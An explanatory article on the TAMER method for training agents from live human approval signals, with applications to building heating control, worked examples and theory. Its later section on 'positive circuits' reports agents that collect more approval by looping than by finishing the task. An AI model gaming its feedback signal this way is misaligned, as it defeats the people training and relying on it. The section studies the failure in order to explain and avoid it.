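# Training controllers with live human feedback: the TAMER approach and its use in heating, cooling and other control tasks

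## Background: learning controllers and the people who correct them

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a method for teaching a computer program a task by signalling approval or disapproval while the program performs it. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the method and tested it on Tetris. The teacher has to watch and judge the program's performance, but doesn't need to know how to program or be good at the task. Building engineers, working on a different problem, have developed something similar. Office workers can report "too hot" or "too cold" through an app, and residents can turn the thermostat up or down. Engineers can program a controller to respond by changing its target temperature or the weight it gives to comfort against energy use.

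In both fields, human feedback means any signal a person gives about a controller's behaviour or its results while it runs. But someone training a Tetris program has agreed to teach and watches each move, while an office worker has a job to do and may never think about the controller. A method that learns well from the trainer may therefore learn badly, or learn the wrong thing, from the office worker.

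### One room and its controller

A program that heats a single room is a simple example of a controller. Once an hour it reads the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day, which together make up the state. It then chooses an action, here the amount of power the heater gets for the next hour. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and it can be as crude as "full power below 20 °C, otherwise off". After each action the program receives a reward, a number that is higher when things went better.

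In reinforcement learning the program, which researchers call the agent, improves its policy by trial and error so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. The quantity it tries to maximise is the return, a weighted sum of all future rewards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The weight γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose it is 5 a.m. and the occupant gets up at 6. Heating now costs 30 cents of electricity but spares the occupant a cold hour, which the designer has priced at 3 dollars. With γ = 0, the agent counts only the 30 cents and leaves the heater off. With γ = 0.9, it calculates −0.30 + 0.9 × 3.00 = +2.40 and switches the heater on. An agent with γ = 0 is called myopic. Because walls and radiators respond slowly, a myopic agent with this kind of reward will heat a building too late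 every morning.

Many agents learn by estimating an action value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this type, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state and α is a step size. The agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in s′. If a reward comes hours after the action that led to it, the agent needs many updates before its estimate for that action reflects the reward. Working out which past actions a signal refers to is called the credit assignment problem, and it takes a different form when the signal comes from a person.

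### Why the reward is hard to write

Someone has to supply the agent above with the figure of 3 dollars for a cold hour. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, chose such a figure for a reinforcement-learning controller that they ran for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Their reward subtracted 15 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, a further sum for peak power, and 3 dollars for each degree Celsius by which the house missed its target for an hour. The electricity price came from local rates. The team set the discomfort price by hand in preliminary simulations, adjusting it until the balance between comfort and energy looked reasonable. These prices make one degree of discomfort for one hour equivalent to 20 kilowatt-hours, and no evidence from outside the simulations supports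 that ratio.

After correction for weather, the controller cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9% compared with a constant temperature setting, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 38.3%. It also kept the house cooler than the alternative controller that the team ran for another month, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. A larger penalty for discomfort might have prevented these reports and given up some of the saving, but the team could not have measured the right penalty with any instrument.

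A temperature that suits one person may not suit another. *Revisiting individual and group differences in thermal comfort based on ASHRAE database* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws on a large collection of surveys in which people in real buildings rated how warm they felt on a seven-point scale. In most of the 25 studies compared, ratings at the same indoor temperature spread by half a point to two points. These differences limit how well any controller can satisfy the people sharing a room. According to *Enhancing thermal comfort in shared building spaces* (2025), each additional 1 °C in the standard deviation of the members' preferred temperatures lowers a group's best possible satisfaction rate by about 18%.

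One person's preference can also change. A subject in *Heat Flux Sensing for Machine-Learning-Based Personal Thermal Comfort Modeling* was comfortable between 22.1 and 23.6 °C in the first half of an experiment and between 25.4 and 26.6 °C in the second, after the temperature trend had reversed. Among office workers in Britain, Sweden and Japan, *Visual Thermal Landscaping* (2019) distinguishes people who consistently want it warmer or cooler, people whose preference fluctuates, and people who tolerate almost any temperature. Comfort also depends on more than temperature. *Thermostat wars?* cites research in which a person's sense of control over the temperature is among the strongest predictors of how comfortable that person feels, a factor missing from a reward function that includes only temperature and energy use.

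Knox and Stone argued in 2008 that a reward is hard to define when a task has several goals, as driving does, and when the correct policy depends on the preferences of the person the agent serves. Heating a room meets both conditions, which is the main reason to let people correct the controller directly.

### Setpoints, predicted votes and predictive control

Most building controllers in use today do not learn. They try to keep the temperature at a target value, called the setpoint. The simplest thermostat switches the heater fully on when the room falls a certain amount below the setpoint and off when the room reaches the setpoint. This gap keeps the heater from switching constantly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites temperature swings of at least 1.1 °C under such control, partly because hot water left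 in the radiators keeps warming the room after the heater stops. Better controllers vary the heating power continuously, based on how far the temperature is from the setpoint and how long the difference has lasted. More ambitious methods often choose the setpoint and leave the existing controller to track it. In the Indiana house, for instance, the learning controller sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour, rounded to half a degree.

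Engineers who cannot ask occupants how they feel often calculate it, usually with the predicted mean vote (PMV), a formula that estimates a group's average rating from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The current international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), computes PMV from physical activity, clothing, air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity, and uses it to predict the percentage of people who will be dissatisfied. The formula is based on climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mostly students. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, checked it against surveys from real buildings. It gave the right category for only 34% of individual votes, with an average error of one point. PMV is meant to predict group averages rather than individual votes, but it fitted the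 averages poorly too. When it predicted extremes, people on average reported much milder sensations, so a controller that relies on it may use energy to correct discomfort that occupants don't feel.

Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the fixed rule with repeated planning. The controller holds a model of how the building warms and cools, takes in a weather forecast, and searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over a horizon such as the next 24 hours. It carries out the first action only, measures the result, and plans again from there. The rival controller in the Indiana house worked this way, and the cost it minimised had the same three parts as the learning agent's reward:

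$$w_d \max_{\ell}\, u_{\ell} \;+\; \Delta t \sum_{\ell} \big[\, w_e\, u_{\ell} + w_{c,\ell}\, |T_{\ell} - T_{\text{target},\ell}|\,\big]$$

where u is electric power, T is indoor temperature, Δt is the length of a time step, and the weights w price peak power, energy and discomfort. Mulayim and colleagues let this controller reset its discomfort price every 12 hours to the lowest value that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied people under 10%. They then multiplied the result by 1.1 during the day and by 0.2 at night, factors they had again tuned by hand. The comfort side of the objective thus rested on a formula and two manual corrections, with no direct word from the occupants.

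MPC saved 18.1% in the Indiana house, and *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* describes a large office building where it ran from 2020 to 2025 and cut energy use by 45% in its efficiency mode. Yet Pritoni, Kim and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory note that market adoption is still limited after three decades of work. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* and came to a similar conclusion about advanced building control in general.

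### Three ways to correct a controller

A person can give an agent feedback by judging the action it has just taken. For example, someone watches the agent place a Tetris piece and presses a button to mark it as a good move. This feedback is purely evaluative, because the agent learns how good its choice was but has to find out for itself what would have been better.

A person can also judge a result. An occupant who votes "too hot" is judging the room, and how hot it feels depends on hours of earlier heating, the sun, how many people are present and what they are wearing. If the controller turns the heater off at two o'clock and an occupant votes "too hot" ten minutes later, while the radiators are still warm, an agent that treats the vote as a judgment of its latest action will count it against turning the heater off, which was the right decision. Unlike "bad move", though, the vote shows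 which way the temperature should change.

An override goes further, because the person takes the decision away from the controller. Turning the dial from 20 to 23 °C shows which way the person wants the temperature to change and by how much, and it takes effect at once. But the controller can then no longer observe what its own choice would have led to. People also turn dials for many reasons, including disagreements with others in the household, so Kang, Pathak and colleagues (2026) recorded comfort and thermostat changes separately in *Longitudinal monitoring of twenty homes reveals spatiotemporal dynamics which require new models*. Their 41 participants were prompted at random times while at home to answer short surveys about how warm and how satisfied they felt, and an app logged who changed the thermostat and when.

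Money can also make overrides a less reliable sign of discomfort. Some electricity companies adjust customers' thermostats remotely during peak demand. Customers can usually reverse the change, but they may lose a payment if they do. Kang and colleagues mention one such programme in which up to 30% of customers overrode the company's control. Some of the others may have been uncomfortable but put up with a warm house for the payment.

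### Trainers and occupants

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) designed TAMER for a trainer who observes the agent, understands how to measure success at the task, and gives positive or negative signals to judge what the agent has just done. They argue that an attentive trainer removes most of the credit-assignment problem by considering an action's long-term effects and responding soon after it. The agent can therefore be myopic, because it doesn't need to look ahead itself.

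Little of this holds for an occupant, a person who is in the building but doesn't run it. Occupants rarely see what the controller is doing. They feel the result, often much later, and speak up mainly when something bothers them. The three discomfort reports from the Indiana house came during a month in which the controller made roughly 720 hourly decisions. The controller learned from measured temperature and power and did not use the reports. Occupants also have no particular reason to consider the energy bill, especially in an office where the employer pays it. Operators, the people responsible for running a building or machine, fall in between. They know the equipment and have a professional interest in how it performs, but they step in to fix problems and seldom to teach the controller.

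Silence from a trainer or a building occupant is ambiguous. Knox and Stone had their agent learn nothing from moments without feedback, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention or might have left, content with the result. An occupant who says nothing may be comfortable, or may be out, asleep, or convinced that complaining is useless. Because occupants give no feedback most of the time, a building controller cannot ignore silence so easily.

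### Before TAMER

Animal trainers had long taught by reward alone. In clicker training, the trainer first pairs a clicking sound with a treat. The click then becomes a reward itself, which the trainer can give at the moment the animal does the right thing. Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues applied the technique to a robot dog, and Bruce Blumberg and colleagues applied it to a simulated dog that learned sequences of actions and linked them to spoken cues. As Knox and Stone point out, neither group measured its system against an explicit standard of performance, so it is hard to tell how well the technique would work on other tasks.

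Other researchers added human reward to the task's own reward. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen that learned by Q-learning from the sum of the two at each step. The chat agent Cobot also treated human reward as ordinary reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people use the reward button not only to grade past actions, as this design assumes, but also to reward the robot in advance for something they want it to do. When the researchers modified the robot to accept guidance as well, its learning improved on several measures in a second study with human teachers. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also observed that teachers change how they give reward as they form an idea of how the learner works, so the same button press can mean different things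 early and late in a session.

Unlike these earlier designs, TAMER leaves out the task's own reward and learns to predict the trainer's feedback. It also differs from the later practice, common with language models, in which people compare pairs of finished outputs and developers train a reward model on those comparisons before using it to train the agent. With live feedback, the person responds to the agent's current behaviour and the agent can change within seconds, so each adapts to the other during training.

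## The TAMER algorithm step by step

### The shaping problem

Researchers usually describe a learning agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, the starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. Knox and Stone replace the reward function with a human trainer. The agent still observes a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action in each. From time to time it also receives the trainer's signal as a number h, positive for approval and negative for disapproval. The agent never sees the trainer's measure of success, but it has to find the policy that scores best on that measure from these signals alone.

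Knox and Stone call this the shaping problem. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the word "shaping" for training an animal by rewarding closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it often has the narrower meaning of adding extra rewards to the task's own reward. TAMER keeps human feedback separate from the task's reward, even when a task has a coded one. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, argue that adding the two destroys information, because a judgment of a recent action and a task reward mean different things. The designer would also have to decide how many points of task reward one button press is worth, and might have to retune that figure for every task and trainer.

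An agent can earn approval and still fail at the task. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore separate the learning objective, which the agent maximises, from the task objective, by which people ultimately judge it. In the TAMER experiments, the researchers told the trainers the task objective, such as clearing as many lines as possible in Tetris. The researchers could then evaluate the agent using a score it had not learned from.

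### Why prediction can replace planning

A program that learns checkers from the result alone gets a reward of 0 for every move until the game ends. A person who knows the game can object to a bad move straight away, even if the move loses no pieces.

Because the objection already takes the future into account, Knox and Stone can reduce learning to prediction. They suppose that the trainer has a function H(s, a), which gives the signal that the trainer would send for action a in state s. The agent learns a model of H, written Ĥ, from examples in which the state and action are the input and the trainer's signal is the correct answer. This is supervised learning, the same kind of problem as predicting a house's price from past sales. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal:

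$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s, a')$$

The Q-learning formula shows what has changed. With the discount factor γ set to 0 and the human signal h in place of the reward r, the term for the next state vanishes:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,h - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The result is a running prediction of the trainer's signal. In the cold-morning example, heating at 5 a.m. had an immediate reward of −0.30 but an action value of +2.40. TAMER treats the trainer's signal as an estimate of the action value, on whatever scale the trainer uses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) describe human feedback as closer to a noisy and slightly late action value than to an ordinary reward.

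*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as "reward replacement" because the agent maximises predicted human approval instead of a task reward. The label fits what the agent maximises, but readers could take it to mean that the agent also plans ahead with the new reward. Knox and Stone considered such planning in 2009 and rejected it as unnecessary computation, because H already determines which action to take.

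The model doesn't have to reproduce the trainer's numbers. It only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would:

$$\hat H(s,a_1) > \hat H(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

If the trainer would give +2 for one action and −1 for another, predictions of 0.3 and −0.1 lead to the same choice as the true values. This matters because a trainer gives few signals, and a model that learns in small steps may never reach those values.

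The model has to take the action as an input as well as the state. When Knox and colleagues tried to predict the trainer's feedback from the state alone, the agent learned almost nothing. The trainer would have had to give feedback that ranked all the states correctly, and even a simple game has a huge number of states. When the model also takes the action as an input, the trainer only has to give feedback that leads it to predict the highest value for the best action in each state.

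The claim that trainers weigh long-term effects was a conjecture in 2009. Knox and colleagues said they had not tested it directly, and offered the agents' fast learning in Tetris as support. That evidence is fairly weak, because a bad placement in Tetris usually leaves a visible gap or a tall column, so the trainer needs little foresight to object to it. It doesn't establish whether people judge as well when the consequences are less obvious.

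### The basic loop

When actions come slowly enough for the trainer to judge each one, the agent repeats five operations at every time step:

1. It reads the trainer's signal h since the previous time step.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the signal it had predicted for the action under judgment, and corrects the model.
3. It reads the current state.
4. It predicts the signal for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.
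5. It stores a description of that choice for the next comparison and waits.

Knox and Stone leave the type of model open. In their own experiments they used a linear model, which describes each pair of state and action by a list of numbers **f**, called features, and multiplies each feature by a learned weight. The prediction is the sum of the products, **w** · **f**. The error and the correction are

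$$\delta = h - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}, \qquad \mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,\delta\,\mathbf{f}$$

If the trainer's feedback was more positive than the model predicted, δ is positive and the update raises the prediction for this choice. The weights of features with large values change most, and the weights of features with a value of zero do not change. The rule is gradient descent on the squared error, so each update moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Because other states share the same features, one feedback signal also changes the predictions for states the agent has never visited.

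The Tetris features describe the board and include the height of each column, the differences between neighbouring columns and the number of covered holes. For each possible placement, Knox and Stone's agent works out the resulting board and subtracts the current features from the new ones, so each action is represented by the change it makes. The agent needs a model of what its actions do, but it looks only one placement ahead and ignores which piece will come next.

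The trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, and can press either key several times for emphasis. Feedback on one piece arrives while the next is falling, after the agent has decided where to place that next piece. The agent can therefore repeat a mistake once before the first disapproval takes effect.

Knox and Stone also published instructions for turning an existing reinforcement-learning program into a TAMER agent. They start from Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning, in a task with no more than one action per second. The programmer sets the discount factor to 0, makes the agent always take the action with the highest value, and replaces the reward with the human signal. A signal of zero should cause no update. The programmer also switches off eligibility traces, which pass part of each correction back to earlier actions, and considers lowering the step size α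 to 0.01 or less. Knox and Stone recommend starting from a program that already learns the task well, because most of it, including the features, stays the same.

### Exploring without random actions

Reinforcement-learning agents commonly take some random actions, because otherwise they may never discover anything better than what they already do. TAMER agents have mostly done without random actions, because the trainer's disapproval leads them to try something else.

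Suppose the model has a separate weight for each action and a step size of 0.2, and in some state it predicts 0.3 for action A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. The agent takes A and the trainer responds with −1. The prediction for A falls to 0.3 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.3) = 0.04, so the next time the agent is in this state it takes B. If the trainer responds to B with −1 as well, the prediction for B falls to −0.12 and the agent goes back to A. Another −1 lowers the prediction for A to about −0.17, and the agent tries C for the first time.

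This only works while the trainer keeps objecting. If the trainer approves of A when it is merely acceptable, the prediction for A rises and the agent has no reason to try C, however good C might be. Knox and Stone say that an agent needs some other way to explore when the trainer doesn't know about an action or can't tell how good it is. For a related reason, their instructions for the Mountain Car task, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, warned trainers against settling for a car that was "good enough" when it could do much better.

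### When the trainer is silent

When the trainer gives no feedback, the signal is zero and TAMER does not update its model. Silence is ambiguous, so Knox and Stone treat the action as an unlabeled example.

If the agent instead treated silence as a judgment of 0, it would slowly lose what it had learned. For example, if one action has a predicted signal of 0.8, another has 0.3, and the step size is 0.1, each silent step would shrink the first prediction by a tenth. After ten steps it would be 0.28, and the agent would switch to the other action even though the trainer had approved of the first and never criticised it. Under the actual rule, the policy stays fixed once feedback stops. Most of the Tetris trainers relied on this without knowing it when they stopped giving feedback after a few games because they were satisfied that they could not improve the agent further.

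This rule discards useful information, because silence often carries meaning. A trainer who watches closely and says nothing may mean that the action was all right. Knox later adapted the method to a physical robot and gave the trainer an extra button that switched training on and off, to distinguish a finished session from a pause between signals.

### Crediting a delayed signal

In Tetris the agent acts less than once a second, and the trainer can easily judge each placement. In Mountain Car it acts about every 150 milliseconds. By the time the trainer has judged an action and pressed a key, the agent has taken several more, and the basic loop would attach the signal to the wrong action.

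In 2008 Knox and Stone suggested using eligibility traces for such tasks. The latest action would get the full signal, and each earlier action would get a fixed fraction of what the next one got. But this gives the largest share to an action that the trainer had no time to react to. The version they published in 2009 bases the shares on human reaction times instead.

It assumes that each signal refers to a single past action and asks how likely each recent action is to be the one. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds between an action and the trainer's response. Number the time steps backwards from the signal, and let tᵢ be how long before the signal step i began, with t₀ = 0. The credit for step i is the probability that the delay falls within that step:

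$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

Knox and Stone admit that a signal will sometimes refer to more than one action. They expect the error to be small because the credit already spreads over neighbouring steps.

Knox and colleagues drew on a 1984 experiment by William Hockley to choose the shape of f. Hockley measured how long people took to search a display and press a button. Knox and colleagues proposed a gamma distribution, a curve that is zero for the shortest delays, rises quickly and then tails off slowly. They also suggested fitting the curve to each trainer with a short reaction test before the session. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used a simpler distribution in which every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely.

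The agent then combines the features of the recent steps, weighted by their credits, and makes one update with the result:

$$\mathbf{F} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i, \qquad \delta = h - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{F}, \qquad \mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,\delta\,\mathbf{F}$$

### One signal, worked through

A much smaller model than the one in the experiment is enough to follow a signal through these formulas. Let v be the car's velocity, scaled so that −1 is full speed to the left and +1 is full speed to the right. Let a be the push from the engine, −1 for left, 0 for none and +1 for right. The model has two features. The product av is positive when the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, and a gives the direction of the push. With weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted signal is

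$$\hat H = 0.2\,av + 0.1\,a = a\,(0.2\,v + 0.1)$$

The agent therefore pushes left whenever v is below −0.5 and right whenever it is above.

The car is now rolling up the left-hand slope and slowing down. The trainer wants the agent to keep pushing left, so that the car climbs higher and comes back with more speed. The agent pushes left for two steps, and the trainer presses the key for approval. By the time the signal arrives, the car has slowed past −0.5 and the agent has switched to pushing right.

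| Time before the signal | Velocity v | Push a | Features (av, a) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.45 s | −0.8 | −1 | (0.8, −1) | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 s | −0.6 | −1 | (0.6, −1) | 0.375 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 s | −0.4 | +1 | (−0.4, 1) | 0.25 |
| 0.15 to 0 s | −0.2 | +1 | (−0.2, 1) | 0 |

The credits follow from the flat distribution, which has a density of 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The latest step lies below 0.2 seconds and gets no credit. The step before it overlaps the range for 0.1 seconds and gets 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The two older steps lie fully inside the range and get 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 each.

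The weighted features are

$$F_1 = 0.375(0.8) + 0.375(0.6) + 0.25(-0.4) = 0.425$$

$$F_2 = 0.375(-1) + 0.375(-1) + 0.25(1) = -0.5$$

The model's prediction for this mixture is 0.2 × 0.425 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.035. The trainer sent +1, so the error is 0.965. With a step size of 0.1 the new weights are

$$w_1 = 0.2 + 0.1(0.965)(0.425) \approx 0.241$$

$$w_2 = 0.1 + 0.1(0.965)(-0.5) \approx 0.052$$

The agent now switches from left to right at a velocity of about −0.21 instead of −0.5. It has learned to push left for longer, as the trainer wanted, even though a quarter of the credit went to a push in the wrong direction. With the step size of 0.01 that Knox and Stone recommend, the same signal would have moved the weights a tenth as far.

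Without credit assignment, the agent would have attached the whole signal to its latest action and learned the opposite. The features would have been (−0.2, 1), the error 0.94 and the new weights about 0.181 and 0.194. With those weights, the agent would push right at every possible velocity, even though the trainer had approved of a push to the left.

Averaging features is harmless in a linear model, where the prediction for an average equals the average of the predictions. In other models it can cause problems, because the average may describe a situation that can't occur. The mixture above has a "push" of −0.5, which isn't an action the car can take. By 2012 Knox and Stone had changed the procedure so that each time step produces one training example, labeled using all the feedback signals credited to it, and the model learns from real states and actions.

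### Standards that change during training

Knox and colleagues give the example of teaching a dog to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the owner rewards the dog just for approaching the wall. Once it does that reliably, the owner saves the larger rewards for touching the wall, and later for touching it higher up. By then, just approaching the wall earns little or nothing. If people train programs in the same way, the function H changes as the agent improves, and old signals become misleading.

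TAMER deals with this by updating the model a little after every signal, so that recent feedback outweighs old feedback. For a single feature with a value of 1, each new signal reduces the influence of all earlier ones by a fraction equal to the step size, α. A signal loses half its influence after about seven more signals when α is 0.1, and after about 69 when α is 0.01. A small step size limits the effect of an accidental key press but also makes the agent slower to adapt to a trainer who has become stricter.

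The rule about silence also limits how a trainer can become stricter. The dog's owner does so partly by giving weaker rewards and partly by giving fewer. A TAMER agent can learn from weaker rewards, because they fall short of its predictions, but it learns nothing when the trainer stops giving rewards, because it ignores zero feedback. To withdraw approval from something the agent has already learned, the trainer has to give weaker approval or actively disapprove.

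In 2009 there was little evidence that trainers' standards rise over time. Knox and Stone said they had not studied this experimentally, and pointed to the chat agent Cobot, which received less and less feedback even as it learned its users' preferences. But the feedback would also have declined if users had lost interest. Knox and colleagues acknowledged that standards could fall too, with a bored trainer accepting behaviour they would have objected to earlier.

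More recent data show that live feedback is inconsistent, but not why. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who had each rated agents continuously for five to ten minutes in each of three video games. They used an image-recognition model to find moments that looked alike. In two of the games, the same person had given similar moments very different ratings, and the pattern was less clear in the third. Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting expectations, for example when a person first rewards an agent for exploring and later wants it to head for the goal. Lapses of attention could also explain it, or the person may have responded to differences that the image model did not detect.

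To fix this, they compare ratings only within five-second windows, assuming that a person's standards hardly change in that time. The agent learns which of two moments the person preferred and ignores the absolute scores. When the feedback was good, this worked better than fitting a model to the raw ratings, which is what TAMER does. But the raw-ratings method they tested fitted one model to a whole session's ratings after the person had left. TAMER updates during the session and gives recent signals more weight, so the result doesn't show how much TAMER would gain from comparing ratings within short windows.

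### What the method assumes

TAMER depends on a trainer who pays attention and judges consistently, so Knox and Stone took steps to encourage both. They told Mountain Car trainers that the agent learns best from consistent feedback given very soon after the event, and that more frequent feedback generally helps, up to a point. The AI students and postdocs who trained the car had to drive it themselves beforehand, until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. In the Tetris study, whoever trained the best player could choose between a bottle of vodka and a dinner. The method doesn't require these measures, but the early results come from people who were prepared and had a reason to try.

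The trainer also has to see what the agent is doing and what it is responding to. This proved harder with a physical robot than on a screen. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught a wheeled robot to move in relation to an object the trainer carried. Sessions failed most often because the cameras lost sight of the object. The robot then kept acting on the object's last known position while the trainer, unaware of this, judged it by the real one. The team added an alarm that sounded whenever tracking failed. The robot also took a moment to start moving after choosing a new action, so they made each action last at least 1.5 seconds to give the trainer time to see which one was under way.

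To judge actions well, the trainer must also think ahead, because the agent does not. The trainer has to know which action is right in each situation and teach it there. To guide a robot to a goal, for instance, the trainer has to approve of the left turn at one corner and the right turn at the next. An agent that considered future approval could learn the turns from approval at the goal alone, which would be less work for the trainer. Knox and Stone named tasks with delayed results as a case in which TAMER might need modification. Heating is one such task, since a room can take hours to respond.

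They raised the same doubt about behaviour that is sometimes hidden from the trainer. In both cases the feedback may come too late for the credit formula. With the Mountain Car settings, an action that ended more than 0.6 seconds before the signal gets no credit. Widening the window helps only a little. The robot's window ran from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and stretching it to cover several hours would spread each signal over so many actions that it would hardly distinguish between them.

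The formula also assumes that feedback is about past actions, but people give rewards in advance too. In Thomaz and Breazeal's simulated kitchen, 15 of 18 people rewarded the robot for objects it had not yet touched. TAMER would credit such a reward to the agent's most recent actions. Knox and Stone could only ask their trainers not to reward actions they expected the agent to take. Knox and colleagues thought an agent that could learn from both kinds of feedback would do better, but saw no obvious way to divide the credit between past and future actions.

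Even a perfect trainer can teach only what the model can represent. If two situations call for different actions but have identical features, feedback on one will overwrite feedback on the other. A person judging a room may be responding to a draught, a heavy sweater or a bad night's sleep, but a controller that measures only temperature and power has no feature for any of these.

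## Theory: what a learner should take a human signal to mean

When a trainer presses the approval key, the agent receives only a number, such as +1. The programmer has to decide beforehand how the agent should interpret that number. Depending on this choice, the same key presses can teach the agent its task or teach it to walk in circles.

The oldest reading treats approval as ordinary reward, so the agent tries to maximise the total it will receive over time:

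$$h_{t+1} + \gamma\, h_{t+2} + \gamma^2 h_{t+3} + \dots$$

TAMER treats the human signal as a direct score for the latest action and picks the action with the highest predicted score, $\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats it as evidence about which action is right. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that approval means the action was better than what the agent usually does. According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), researchers first used criticism as reward and later found that using it as information about the policy was more efficient.

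### Why an agent may avoid the goal

In a hypothetical corridor, cell A is next to cell B, and B is next to the goal. The trainer gives +1 for every step forward, including the last step into the goal, and −0.5 for a step back. The task and the feedback both end at the goal.

An agent in B can finish and collect 1. It can also step back to A, step forward to B and keep repeating this. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth

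$$-0.5 + 0.99(1) + 0.99^2(-0.5) + 0.99^3(1) + \dots = \frac{-0.5 + 0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 25$$

An agent that maximises total approval therefore never finishes, even though the trainer praised every step towards the goal and criticised every step away from it. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the agent compares only the immediate signals, −0.5 and 1, and finishes. In this corridor, looping becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.82.

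Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit because its rewards add up to more than zero. Extra praise at the goal helps only if it is worth more than repeating the loop forever, and here the trainer would need about 25 key presses of praise to achieve that. With γ = 1, repeating the loop is worth an infinite amount, so no reward at the goal is large enough. The trainer could instead remove the circuit by punishing a step back as strongly as they praise a step forward.

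Few trainers are that strict. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone added up the feedback of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more approval than disapproval, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game had mostly approved.

Earlier designers had worked around the problem, apparently without identifying it. Programmers rarely set a discount factor below 0.9 when they write the reward themselves, but most earlier projects that used human reward set it between 0.7 and 0.9. One controller for a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted about 13% as much as an immediate one.

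To see what far-sighted agents would do with real feedback, Knox and Stone took the models that TAMER had learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers and used the predicted approval as reward. With γ = 1, the agents for all 19 models failed to reach the top of the hill within the 400-step episode, the worst possible result. With γ = 0.99, 18 failed. For every trainer, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted approval per episode than the agent with γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the failing agents, all of which were moving in loops. But the 19 people had trained a myopic agent, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead.

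### VI-TAMER and the 30-cell maze

Knox and Stone therefore built a far-sighted agent that people could train live. VI-TAMER learns a model of the trainer's feedback, as TAMER does, but then plans with it. It keeps an estimate V of how much future approval each state leads to, and improves the estimates by repeating

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

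Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The algorithm is named after this planning method, value iteration, which requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. The agent takes the action with the largest value in the brackets. With γ = 0, only the predicted signal is left, so the agent chooses as TAMER does.

The task was a 30-cell maze with a shortest route of 19 moves to the goal. A simulated robot moved every 0.8 seconds, and between moves the agent updated its estimates for all 30 cells about 40 times. This kept its policy close to the best possible for the approval it currently predicted, so Knox and Stone could attribute differences between groups to the discount factor rather than to poor planning. Unlike the basic TAMER agent, this one also learned from moves that received no feedback, which it counted as zero.

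The trainers were online workers who had to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible. They first steered it to the water themselves and then had a practice session. The researchers let them choose their own feedback strategy and paid a 25% bonus to the half whose robots performed best.

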